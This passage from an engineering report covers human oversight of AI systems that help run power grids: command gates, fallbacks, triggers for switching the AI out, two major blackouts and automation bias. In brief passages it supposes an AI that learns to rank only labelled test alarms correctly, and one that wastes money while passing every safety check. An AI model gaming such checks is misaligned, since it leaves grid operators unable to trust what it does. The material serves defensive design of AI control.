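A gate that checks commands one at a time can approve each step towards a blackout. The battery that runs empty before the evening peak was one example, and the theory behind simplex architectures explains the general problem. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it is within all limits now, and recoverable if the safe controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. Every recoverable state is admissible, but there are some admissible states from which the safe controller cannot keep the system within its limits.

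Suppose that by 4 pm the AI has shut down several fast power stations to save money. The remaining stations can raise their output by 30 MW a minute, but from 5 pm demand grows by 40 MW a minute. Each shutdown passed its check and the grid is within every limit at 4 pm, but by 6 pm it is 600 MW short.

Ideally, the gate would release only commands that lead to a recoverable state. A common technique is to set the gate's limit below the real one by the most the system could move before the next check. If a line's limit is 1,000 MW, its flow can rise by at most 12 MW a minute, and the gate checks every five minutes, the gate must treat 940 MW as the limit. This works for a single line, but working out all the recoverable states of a large grid, with its weather and thousands of devices, is probably impossible. Simple rules can partly make up for this, such as a minimum reserve, a minimum speed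 at which power stations can raise output, and a cap on the total change per hour.

The order of steps also matters. Suppose the AI wants to move a town from one line to another. The town keeps its power if the AI connects the new line first, but if it disconnects the old line first, the town has no power until the new one is connected. A gate that checks only the final state would approve both plans. Dai and colleagues make a similar point about operational systems in general, where limits have to hold at every step and not just at the end.

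Commands can also conflict when they arrive together. If a line has room for another 50 MW, two commands that each add 40 MW will both pass when the gate checks them against the same snapshot of the grid, but together they overload the line by 30 MW. The gate should therefore check one command at a time and count the effects of commands it has released that don't yet show in the measurements. It can't do this for commands it doesn't receive, such as those from a neighbouring operator's AI, which might use the same spare capacity in the same minute.

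Some commands are safe for the grid but still wrong. Moving output from a cheap power station to an expensive one breaks no operating limit, so an AI that did this every five minutes could waste a lot of money while passing every safety check. Rafy notes that checking a command's physical consequences can't show whether its purpose is legitimate. The grid operator has to catch these errors another way, such as by comparing costs each day with those of conventional dispatch.

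### Events too fast for the gate

Most of the checks described here are steady-state simulations, so they can miss generators falling out of step in the first seconds after a command. Rafy says *TwinGridShield* does not test dynamic behaviour, and Xia's study also uses only steady states.

Running a full dynamic simulation for every command and every contingency may take too long. Engineers can instead run the simulations beforehand and turn the results into simple limits, such as allowing no more than 1,800 MW to flow from north to south when two particular power stations are off. A gate can check such a limit almost instantly. But the limit is valid only for the conditions the engineers studied, and it may become wrong when a large battery or solar farm connects nearby, so the gate's records should give each limit an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it.

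The gate may not have time to check individual commands when a function works within seconds. In the earlier example of a sudden loss of generation, the frequency fell by 1 Hz in 1.6 seconds, while the full contingency check took two seconds even on 50 processors. In such cases, the grid operator has to build the limits into the equipment. For example, a battery whose inverter cannot deliver more than 5 MW will stay within that limit even if the AI orders 50 MW.

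## Designing the fallback for when the AI fails

When the command gate keeps blocking commands, or the AI system crashes, something else has to run the grid. A grid has no safe "off" state, unlike most machines, such as a train that can brake to a halt or a factory robot that can cut the power to its motors. Customers keep drawing power whether or not anyone is controlling the network, so a controller that stops can cause a blackout.

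The grid operator therefore needs a fallback, which is the conventional automation or manual procedure that takes over from the AI. The operator also needs to know how long the switch to the fallback takes, because a power line can safely carry an overload only for a limited time.

### Which functions can simply stop

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can stop without causing harm, and fail-operational if it has to keep working after part of it has failed. Of the seven functions considered earlier, switching advice is the clearest fail-safe case, because operators can plan the switching themselves, though more slowly, if the AI stops. Alarm sorting can stop too, as long as the screen returns to the full list, although operators will struggle to keep up with all the alarms in bad weather. A local voltage controller can leave the transformer at its last setting for a while, because the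 voltage relay still protects against extreme voltages.

Redispatch can usually pause for a few minutes but then has to resume. Load forecasting can stop for hours, since the scheduling program can use an older forecast until a conventional one is ready. Load shedding is a harder case, because doing nothing spares the customers on the disconnection list but endangers everyone else. In a restoration, operators can pause between steps, but the part of the grid already restarted needs continuous balancing. Frequency control can't pause, as the earlier calculation of 1.6 seconds showed.

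A function that only needed to be fail-safe can later need to be fail-operational, even if its software hasn't changed. For example, if a control room cuts its planning staff because the AI drafts the switching plans, there may be nobody left to write them when the AI stops.

CISA and its partner agencies want AI systems to fail gracefully, without disrupting critical operations. They also advise owners to update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the AI's new failure states and the ways to bypass or replace it. This advice is sound but general, and a grid operator still has to decide what takes over from the AI, when, and for how long.

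### The order of fallbacks

The table gives an order for the redispatch system. The times are illustrations.

| Fallback | Trigger | Time it allows | Its own danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last safe settings | One missed or blocked round of commands | One or two five-minute cycles | Demand climbs while the settings stay still |
| Conventional automation | The holding time runs out, or the grid leaves the operating envelope | Days, if its data are good | It may use the same bad data as the AI |
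| Manual control | The conventional program finds no solution, or operators distrust its data | Hours, with extra staff | People can send far fewer commands |
| Protection | Current, voltage or frequency crosses a relay's fixed setting | None: it acts within fractions of a second or a few seconds | It saves equipment by cutting off supply |

The fallback should hold the last settings the gate released on the basis of fresh data, which may not be the last ones the AI sent. Holding them is safe only while little else changes. If demand climbs by 40 MW a minute, automatic generation control must cover the growing gap from reserve. A reserve of 400 MW would be gone in ten minutes, and well before that the grid could not withstand the loss of a large generator. The limit on holding should therefore depend on the remaining reserve as well as the time elapsed. Some orders, such as one to discharge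 a battery, should not be held at all.

The conventional dispatch program should run continuously in the background and log its results, so that it can take over with current data on the grid and staff will notice if it breaks. Staff can easily neglect a program that never controls anything, and after two years its model of the grid may omit the newest batteries or still include a power station that has closed.

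Manual control is slow when there are many devices. If an operator needs two minutes to instruct each power station by telephone, instructing 30 stations takes an hour. Operators therefore need a list, prepared beforehand, of the few stations that could reduce the load on each important line. If they suspect false measurements, they should skip the conventional program and switch directly to manual control, using readings they can confirm with staff on site.

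Protection is always on beneath the other fallbacks, so nobody has to switch to it. The AI must have no access to the protection settings. This rules out products that let AI adjust protection in real time, like the one mentioned earlier, unless separate relays with fixed settings back them up.

### What should trigger the switch

CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance drops too far. They give no numbers, so the grid operator has to choose them. A separate program should make the switch, since a failing AI may not hand over control.

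The AI system sends a short signal, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds, and three missed heartbeats in a row count as a failure. The heartbeat can continue after the system freezes if a different part of the software produces it. Each heartbeat should therefore include something that only a working system could supply, such as the answer to a small test problem that changes each time.

Every measurement needs a timestamp from when the meter took it, so that the program can reject stale data. Timestamps won't reveal a meter that keeps sending its last value with a new time, but the program can catch many of these faults by checking that the power flowing into each substation roughly equals the power flowing out.

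Repeated rejections by the gate can be a sign that the AI has lost track of the grid's state, but the right threshold for triggering the fallback depends on how often the gate rejects safe proposals. Suppose three rejections in a row trigger the fallback, and the gate wrongly rejects 3% of safe proposals. If these errors are independent, the redispatch system, which makes 105,120 proposals a year, will trigger the fallback by accident about three times a year. The most protective gate in Xia's experiment rejected 22% of safe requests close to the limit. That rate would cause nearly 900 false triggers a year, and the operators would soon switch the trigger off.

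Leaving the operating envelope is harder to handle than a crash, because it tends to happen in a storm. The program should warn operators before this happens. If the envelope ends at a demand of 22 GW and demand is rising by 40 MW a minute, a warning at 21 GW gives them 25 minutes to bring in extra staff and check that the conventional program is ready.

An operator must also be able to switch to the fallback at any time, without giving a reason and without the AI's cooperation. The simplest way to allow this is a button that makes the gate block everything the AI sends.

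### Smooth transfer, and switching back and forth

Switching from the AI to the conventional program can disturb the grid even if both are working properly. Suppose the AI is running ten power stations, each 60 MW away from where the program would put it. If the program moved them all at once, up to 600 MW of generation would shift from one part of the network to another. The program should start from the present outputs and move each station by at most 20 MW per cycle, which spreads the change over 15 minutes. If a line is already overloaded, the stations that can relieve it should move first and faster.

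A standby controller can itself cause a jolt when it takes over. Many controllers add up the error over time and act on the total. If a standby controller keeps adding while the AI is in charge, it starts with a huge correction for errors it had no power to fix. Engineers avoid this by making the standby controller copy the live settings until it takes over.

The fallback should also cover work the AI leaves unfinished. When the AI stops, the gate should cancel commands that are still waiting. For each switching sequence, engineers should mark the steps after which it is safe to stop, and store instructions for finishing or reversing the sequence if it stops anywhere else.

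Control can also switch back and forth between the AI and the fallback. The example envelope requires fresh measurements from 95% of substations. If the share hovers between 94% and 96%, the AI could lose and regain control every few minutes, and power stations would raise or lower their output with each change. A common remedy is to set different thresholds for losing and regaining control. The AI might lose control below 95% and become eligible to regain it only after 30 minutes above 98%.

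After the fallback takes over, an operator should decide whether the AI returns to control. If the AI caused the problem, the grid will soon look healthy without it, and an automatic return would start the same problem again.

### A time budget for one overloaded line

All the steps of a fallback must be completed within the time the equipment can withstand. In a hypothetical case where a line trips just as the AI fails, and a neighbouring line can stay overloaded for 15 minutes before it sags too far, the whole fallback has to finish within those 15 minutes.

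| Step | Prompt detection (minutes) | Late detection (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that the AI has failed | 0.5 | 5 |
| Conventional optimiser finds a remedy | 2 | 2 |
| Operator decides | 5 | 5 |
| Generators change their output | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 12.5 | 17 |

Detection can take at most three minutes. Missing three heartbeats at ten-second intervals takes the half minute shown in the table, and the fallback then finishes 2.5 minutes early. A program that waits for the AI's next set of commands may need a full five-minute cycle to notice that none has come. In that case the fallback finishes two minutes too late, even if every other step goes exactly as planned.

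The margin of 2.5 minutes is thin. If other alarms are sounding and the operator takes eight minutes to decide, the total is 15.5 minutes and the fallback fails. On a hot, still day the line may withstand the overload for only 12 minutes, so the fallback would be too slow even with a prompt decision. A grid operator should base the time budget on slow response times it has measured in exercises and on the line's rating in such weather.

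Two fairly cheap measures can save time. Keeping the conventional optimiser running in the background avoids most of its two-minute delay. Operators can also approve certain remedies in advance, such as lowering one named power station's output by up to 50 MW when a particular line overloads. The program can then start these remedies at once, and the operator can review them while the generators adjust. Buying faster generators would also save time, but it costs much more.

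### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Some failures leave no time for any such budget. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. Digital Substation puts the lost load at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of experts from grid operators and regulators, led by experts from two unaffected countries. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026.

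The sequence below combines the findings in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) with the preliminary chronology that ENTSO-E (2025) published eleven days after the blackout.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | The voltage in Spain begins to vary noticeably |
| 12:03 to 12:07 and 12:19 to 12:21 | Power and frequency swing back and forth; the Spanish and French operators calm the swings |
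| 12:32:57 | A transformer trips in Granada, and 355 MW of generation is lost |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation trips in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar generation trips in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish and Portuguese system collapses |

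From the Granada trip to the collapse took 27 seconds. Digital Substation gives about 90 seconds because it counts from 12:32.

High voltage caused the grid collapse in Spain and Portugal. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work. When the voltage rose too far, generators disconnected to avoid damage and stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. These losses also left the two countries short of power, and the frequency fell. Relays disconnected customers, the standard remedy for low frequency. But this could not stop the collapse, because it left lines lightly loaded, which pushes the voltage up.

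More inertia would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronised with the rest of Europe either, according to a passage of the final report quoted in *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre.

Several of the fallbacks in this section have close parallels in what went wrong, although none of them was standing in for an AI.

Most renewable generators in Spain ran on a fixed ratio of reactive to useful power, whatever the voltage. A fallback that holds a setting has the same weakness. Operators had also put a direct-current link to France into a fixed-power mode to calm the earlier swings, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's factual report. The link kept exporting from Spain until 12:33:24, three seconds after the other lines to France had opened, while Spain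 was severely short of power. This may have mattered little, since ENTSO-E's simplified diagram of the causes doesn't include the link, but it shows how a sensible setting can stay in place after conditions have changed and it no longer fits.

Manual voltage control was too slow in Spain. Operators there switch shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage, by hand. They had disconnected some during the swings, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and they had no time to connect the rest.

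Protection systems made matters worse in some cases. Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the trips did not comply with the rules, some because generators tripped instantly on brief peaks they should have ridden through. A grid operator that relies on protection as its final safeguard also has to check the settings at other companies' power stations.

The usual warning signs were also missing. Digital Substation reports that, by the operators' own calculations, the grid had satisfied the N-1 rule all morning. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces a section of the final report, states that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. Europe's official scale for classifying incidents counts a high voltage only after it has lasted 30 seconds. A fallback trigger with the same delay would not have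 fired before the blackout.

### Did AI tools fail to warn?

*Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the blackout as an example of AI failure. It says that the grid used AI extensively, and that the AI systems for forecasting and stability support gave no early warning and became effectively unresponsive. If this were true, it would be the most important case on record for anyone planning to give AI control of a grid.

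The official material does not support this claim. Neither the summary in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) nor the panel's slides on its two reports mention an AI system. The causes they list are swings in power, gaps in voltage control, and generators that disconnected or reduced their output quickly. Xiao and colleagues do not name the AI systems they mean. Their sources on the blackout, all from 2025, are a study of its effects on Portugal's health service, a general article on blackouts and a market research note. They do not cite the official investigation.

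Their account of the physics is also doubtful. They write that the loss of about 15 GW within five seconds triggered the blackout. ENTSO-E estimates that Spain had lost 2.5 GW over about 21 seconds by 12:33:18, when the collapse was already under way. The 15 GW figure fits the collapse better than its trigger.

Spanish companies may well have been using AI to forecast solar output that day, and a forecasting tool could have missed something. But there is no public evidence of an AI system that was meant to warn of this danger and failed to. The claim is best treated as unproven, and a grid operator shouldn't cite the blackout as evidence for or against AI control.

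It is also unclear how much a late warning would have helped. After the Granada trip, operators had 19 seconds until the next large loss, and they had to switch the remaining reactors manually. A warning ten minutes earlier might have been useful. In the final seconds, only equipment that responds to voltage automatically, which does not need AI, could have acted in time.

### Faults that disable the AI and its fallback together

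A fallback is of little use if the fault that stops the AI stops the fallback too. Suppose the AI fails once in 1,000 hours and the fallback is out of order 1% of the time. If the two are independent, both are down together once in 100,000 hours, or about every 11 years. If 5% of the AI's failures also disable the fallback, the rate is

0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0000595 per hour

This is about once every 16,800 hours, or a little under two years. As with the command gate, removing the shared causes matters more than improving the rest of the fallback, because even perfecting the rest would lengthen the interval only to 20,000 hours.

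The AI and its fallback can fail together if they share a power supply, a computer room or a communication line. Less obvious shared causes include the clock signal that both use to timestamp measurements, a password server that both need at start-up, and a security update that staff install on every machine the same night. An attacker may also disable both. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, warn that studying physical, operational and cyber failures separately misses the damage they do when they occur together.

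CISA and its partners advise owners to list their AI components and everything that relies on them. The grid operator can add to this list every service that the AI and each fallback need. Any service that both the AI and a fallback need is a candidate for separation. The written list will probably have gaps, so staff can then check it by disconnecting those services one at a time in the test environment.

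Complete separation is expensive, but at least one fallback should depend on very little else. Each power station could store the schedule it received the day before and follow it if it receives nothing from the control room for ten minutes, while its own speed governor keeps responding to frequency. The stored schedule will be somewhat wrong by the afternoon, but following it requires no network, central computer or live measurements, so hardly anything that disables the AI will disable this fallback. Separating updates is cheaper. Staff can install each update on the AI first, then on the fallback a week later, once they know it works.

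### Restarting a dead grid without AI

After a total blackout, most power stations can't restart by themselves, because their pumps and controls need electricity. Operators either bring in power from a neighbouring grid or use black-start stations, which can start without outside supply. They build up small islands of working grid around these stations, keep supply and demand balanced in each one, and then join them together.

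Spain relied first on its neighbours to restart its grid. According to ENTSO-E's chronology, one line from France was live again at 12:44, 11 minutes after the blackout, and the link from Morocco at 13:04. Spanish hydroelectric stations with black-start capability began their own restart procedures in the same period. Power Peak Digest reports eight black-start islands in Spain by 15:30 and lines that tripped repeatedly.

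Portugal had to begin with its only two black-start stations. After failed first attempts, one started at 16:11 and the other at 17:26, nearly five hours into the blackout. Restoration sped up after 18:36, when the first line from Spain came back. Portugal's transmission grid was complete again at 00:22 and Spain's at around 04:00. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports communication problems between distribution companies and large grid users during the restoration.

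A restoration plan should assume that the AI is unavailable throughout. Its computers may have no power, and measurements from substations that have lost power may be missing. Communication links also fail as their batteries run down. In Portugal, during the April 2025 blackout, a radio mast with a four-hour battery would have lost power at 16:33, 22 minutes after the first power station started. Control rooms therefore need printed network diagrams and switching instructions, and telephones with enough backup power for the longest restoration they plan for. After that blackout, 16 hours of backup power looks like a sensible minimum.

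Even a working AI would be unreliable at this stage. After a long outage, refrigerators and heaters that normally run at different times all start at once, so a street that usually draws 1 MW may briefly draw 2 MW or more. A model trained on ordinary days would underestimate this demand, and on a small island that error can bring down everything operators have restored.

After a blackout, the AI should stay locked out until the whole grid is back inside its operating envelope. Before restarting the AI, staff should delete its stored commands and pre-blackout measurements. Otherwise it might resume a plan that no longer fits the network.

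### How often to exercise the fallback

A standby system can break without anyone noticing. If hidden faults occur at a rate of λ a year and staff test every T years, each fault stays hidden for half the interval on average. The share of time for which the fallback is broken is then roughly

λ × T / 2

Suppose the fallback develops a hidden fault once in ten years. With a test every three years, it is broken about 15% of the time. A yearly test reduces this to 5%, and a monthly test to 0.4%.

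Digital Substation reports that the panel's recommendations include mandatory black-start tests every three years, with an extra test after significant changes to a station's voltage regulator or protection. The interval is understandably long, because a full test takes a power station out of normal service and needs an isolated piece of network to energise. Operators can test the station's own start-up more often without energising any lines, which would at least reveal a dead battery or a diesel engine that won't start.

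The switch from AI to conventional automation is much easier to test and much more likely to be needed. It seems reasonable to test it every month, and again after every update to either system, by having the conventional program actually control the grid for several hours. Operators also need to practice manual control, perhaps once a quarter, partly to maintain their skills. Some exercises should be unannounced, because a team that knows when the test is coming will detect the failure much faster than one that doesn't.

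Staff should record how long each step takes and put those times into the budget. If detection took four minutes in the last exercise, the overloaded line in the example would have failed. Staff will usually choose a mild day for a live exercise, which is sensible but shows little about how the fallback would perform in a storm. They should therefore also run and time the conventional program on stored storm cases, including demand at the edge of the envelope and missing measurements.

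## Keeping operators able to supervise and take over

Most of the safeguards described so far rely on a person at some point. An operator approves the load-shedding list, reviews commands the gate has held, and takes manual control when the conventional program finds no solution. These safeguards work only if the operator has time to check, information that doesn't come from the AI, practice in working without it, and permission to overrule it. Daily use of the AI reduces that practice and may also reduce the time for checking, because managers tend to give other work to people who seem less busy.

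The industry wants AI partly because operators are overworked. NERC addressed the subject in a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, which is advisory, unlike its standards. A working group of CIGRÉ, an international association of power engineers, listed data overload and operators' growing mental load among the problems AI could ease. In December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners warned that staff who depend on AI could miss what it misses and lose the skills to run equipment manually. They gave no measurements of these risks.

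### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. An operator makes the first kind of error by approving a harmful redispatch that the AI recommended, and the second by overlooking a failing transformer because the AI ranked its alarm low. People can also trust a machine too little, often because it has raised too many false alarms.

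*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention. If a system is nearly always right, it is reasonable to look elsewhere most of the time, so telling operators to stay alert is unlikely to help much. Looking elsewhere also reduces their situational awareness, which is their understanding of what the grid is doing and what it will do next. An operator who has watched an AI redispatch power stations for six hours may not know why one of them is at half output, and has to work that out before taking over.

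Most of the experimental evidence comes from other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Labelling data is far from grid control, but the finding about effort is easy to apply. If approving a command takes one click and refusing it means filling in a form, operators have an incentive to approve. Both should take one click, and the operator can give reasons later.

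Experts may be less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Another three of the nine tested experts on work like their own and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also tested experts on suitable tasks.

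This is encouraging, since certified operators are experts doing their own job. But most of the studies that found bias involved predictions, which are harder to check than facts, and redispatch depends on predictions of demand and flows. A short experiment also can't show how carefully an operator will check the AI after two years of almost no errors.

### The silent alarms of August 2003

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 shows what can happen when operators don't know that their tools have stopped working. *August 14th Blackout*, the official account by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes how the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled while processing an alarm shortly after 14:14. The operators received no more alarms and no warning that the alarm system itself had failed.

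| Time | What happened | What the control room made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives | The operators see a quiet screen |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company, AEP, calls about a line that tripped and reconnected at 14:27 | They have no alarm for it and do not pursue it |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | The main alarm server fails, then its backup | The computers page the IT staff, who do not tell the operators |
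| 15:05 | A first major line hits a tree and trips | They do not notice |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen | Nobody asks them whether the alarms work |
| 15:19 | AEP calls again to confirm the earlier trip | They answer that without alarms they see no problem |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more major lines hit trees and trip | Calls from power stations and neighbours convince them that something is wrong, but perhaps on another company's grid |
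| 15:42 | An operator tells the IT staff that nothing seems to be updating | First sign that anyone in the room has recognised the computer fault |
| 16:06 | Another line trips and the uncontrolled cascade begins | |

Nobody in the control room recognised the fault for 88 minutes. During most of that time the rest of the system was still collecting valid measurements, so the operators could have found the missing lines by searching through their screens. They saw no reason to search because they took the absence of alarms to mean the grid was healthy. They then relied on this outdated picture to dismiss callers who correctly told them otherwise.

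The backup server didn't help because the alarm program moved to it still stalled and brought it down 13 minutes later. The restart at 15:08 looked successful because the diagnostics checked only that each process was running, not that it was producing alarms. Better communication would have solved only part of the problem. NERC's report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, finds that even the support staff had no way of knowing about the failure for the first 40 minutes, because there were no regular diagnostics on the alarm program.

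A second tool failed silently on the same day. The Midwest ISO, FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, used a program that estimated the state of the grid every five minutes. An analyst switched off its automatic trigger to fix a fault, forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. Because of this and further data problems, the program was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04, so the coordinator couldn't warn FirstEnergy in time.

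Working alarms would have given FirstEnergy's operators about 40 minutes to act after the first line trip, but might not have prevented the blackout. By the end of that time, at about 15:46, the only possible remedy was to disconnect at least 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. The operators had never experienced a major disturbance or trained for one on a simulator. They held the required NERC certificates, but these covered little about emergencies.

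The case is strong evidence about how operators respond to a tool that fails silently, but it doesn't show how often AI fails, because the alarm software was conventional. An AI that sorts alarms could fail in the same way while appearing to run normally. A grid operator can detect this by sending an artificial serious alarm through the whole system every ten minutes and having a separate program check that it appears at the top of the operators' list. The test alarm should be clearly labeled on the screen, but the AI must not be able to read the label, or it could learn to rank only test alarms correctly.

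An unusually long gap between alarms can also trigger a warning. If a control room normally gets 20 alarms an hour and they arrive independently, the chance of none in a given half hour is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Real alarms come in clusters, so the grid operator should base the threshold on its own alarm records.

### How many proposals can one operator approve?

Suppose an operator needs three minutes to check a proposal properly. At 12 proposals an hour, checking takes 36 minutes of every hour. At 40 an hour it would take two hours, which is impossible for one person. If r is the number of proposals per hour, t the minutes needed for each and a the share of the operator's time available for checking, the limit is

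r = 60 × a / t

An operator who can spend half of each hour on approvals can therefore properly check ten proposals an hour. The redispatch system in the earlier examples makes 12 an hour, which is slightly too many for one operator. Handling 40 an hour would take four operators.

A faster AI doesn't shorten the time operators need to check its recommendations. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) presents an assistant that ranks possible switching actions in under three seconds. The operator can test each action in a power-flow simulation before confirming one. The short wait is useful, but if checking takes three minutes, it takes at least 60 times as long as producing the list.

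Averages also understate the operator's workload in the hours that matter most. If eight proposals arrive together in a storm, the operator needs 24 minutes to check them all. By the time the operator decides on the last one, it is nearly five dispatch cycles old and may no longer suit the grid.

Operators who receive more proposals than the limit, say 40 an hour, will either let most of them lapse or approve them after a glance. If they only glance, the AI is in practice acting under supervision, although a person is recorded as approving every command and may take the blame. The grid operator can detect this by logging how long each approval takes. If a proper check needs three minutes and the typical approval takes 20 seconds, most proposals are not being checked properly.

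The grid operator then has to reduce the rate of proposals, add staff or change the delegation level. It can reduce the rate by having the AI ignore small savings and propose only changes that matter. It can move the function up to supervised action only if the function passes the tests for that level, even when staff are too busy to check its proposals. A function that fails those tests should go back to advice or to conventional automation.

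### Reasons an operator can check

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations keep people from trusting an AI blindly. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A fluent explanation of why a redispatch is sensible may therefore do harm, because it sounds convincing but gives the operator nothing to verify.

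A better display would name the overloaded line, show its flow before and after the command, give the worst contingency, and state the age of the measurements. The operator could then compare these with other instruments. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensor data, such as separate voltage readings. As in the command gate, the check needs independent data, because an operator who checks a proposal against the data that misled the AI will probably agree with it. The agencies also suggest asking for clear documentation of the AI's reasoning, but they consider it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for OT.

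The display should also show how uncertain the proposal is. The AI's record in similar conditions is more useful than its own confidence score, which can be high even when the AI is wrong. For example, the display could show that operators rejected 6 of the last 50 proposals made in high wind, which helps an operator decide how closely to check the current one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy for automation bias.

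Another remedy with some experimental support is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. This takes longer, so a control room can't do it every time. If deciding first takes five minutes per proposal instead of three, 12 proposals an hour would leave the operator no time for anything else. Deciding first on only one of the 12 raises the hourly work from 36 minutes to 38, which is manageable on a calm day and keeps operators practised in finding solutions themselves.

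### Approving a plan instead of each command

Operators can also approve several related actions at once. Suppose 40 proposals in an hour belong to five plans, each meant to reduce the load on one power line. If a plan takes six minutes to check, operators can review all five in 30 minutes, instead of spending two hours checking the proposals individually at three minutes each.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* describes GridOptions as one of the first AI decision-support tools in a grid control room. The tool checks for congestion up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators several complete plans for preventing it. Operators remain in full control. Looking ahead moves some of the checking to quieter hours, and having a choice of plans makes operators compare them. The tool's use in a control room shows that this approach is practical, but not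 that it helps operators catch more mistakes.

Approving a group of commands together also lets a bad command through with the good ones. Each group should therefore have one stated purpose, a cap on the total change in MW, and an expiry time. The command gate still has to check every command just before release. If a line trips partway through, approval for the remaining commands should lapse, because the operator approved them based on grid conditions that have since changed.

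### Testing whether operators catch mistakes

An operator who rarely sees a dangerous proposal gets little practice in refusing one. If an operator had to approve each redispatch proposal and 12 arrived every hour, they would see 96 in an eight-hour shift. At the purchase target of 1 unsafe proposal in 10,000, they would see an unsafe one about every 104 shifts. If the command gate removed 99 out of 100 unsafe proposals first, one would reach the operator about every 10,400 shifts, or every 52 years at 200 shifts a year. Shared bad data would make unsafe proposals reach the operator more often, but they could still be years apart.

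The grid operator therefore has to create wrong proposals for practice. Airports similarly add images of fictional weapons to the X-rays that security staff inspect. Control room staff should encounter these proposals mainly in the simulator. A test proposal on the live system would need a hidden mark that makes the gate block it even if the operator approves, and the exercise should stop whenever the grid is under strain.

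*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a good measure of the bias: the number of cases in which a person first judges correctly, then changes to a wrong answer after seeing the machine's advice. This separates the harm done by the advice from mistakes the person would have made anyway. In grid drills, an instructor could record each operator's choice before and after showing the AI's recommendation. Some drills should add time pressure, since earlier studies disagree about its effect on the bias.

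Small samples can also mislead in operator drills. An operator who catches all 20 wrong proposals in a drill could still have a true miss rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. It therefore makes sense to use the whole team's combined results to judge whether approval is a real safeguard, and individual results for training.

Experiments in simulated chemical plants show how to compare different kinds of operator support. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) divided 92 volunteers, most of them chemical engineering students, into four groups of 23. The first group worked with an unfiltered alarm system, and the fourth had an AI support system. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), one group followed on-screen procedures, while the other also received AI suggestions that gave the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded. With 23 people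 per group, success rates must differ by nearly 30 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. A grid operator should run such a comparison with its own certified staff and include cases in which the AI is wrong or stops giving advice.

### Practising without the AI

Manual skill declines because the AI takes over the work that used to maintain it. Suppose a control room with six crews handled 60 manual redispatches a week, or ten per crew. If the AI takes 95% of them, each crew handles one every two weeks. Those that remain will often be the hardest, because the AI hands over cases outside its operating envelope. Few studies have directly measured how fast control room staff lose skills this way, so a grid operator should test its own staff before introducing the AI and repeat the same exercises each year.

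Simulator drills with the AI switched off are the safest form of practice, and they can include storms and blackouts that nobody would stage on a real grid. Drills could draw on the FirstEnergy case, for example by combining a frozen alarm list with phone calls that are correct but puzzling. Crews should also practise sharing information. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that FirstEnergy's operators rarely passed important clues to each other, partly because they sat in separate rooms and kept separate handwritten logs.

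Picault and Goubet report that experienced operators have little capacity to mentor newcomers, and suggest an AI agent could help trainees explore the grid through simulation tools without first mastering each tool. This could be useful, but research on other office work, summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, found that people with fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal while learning the least. Trainees should therefore have to solve the same kind of problem without the agent before they qualify.

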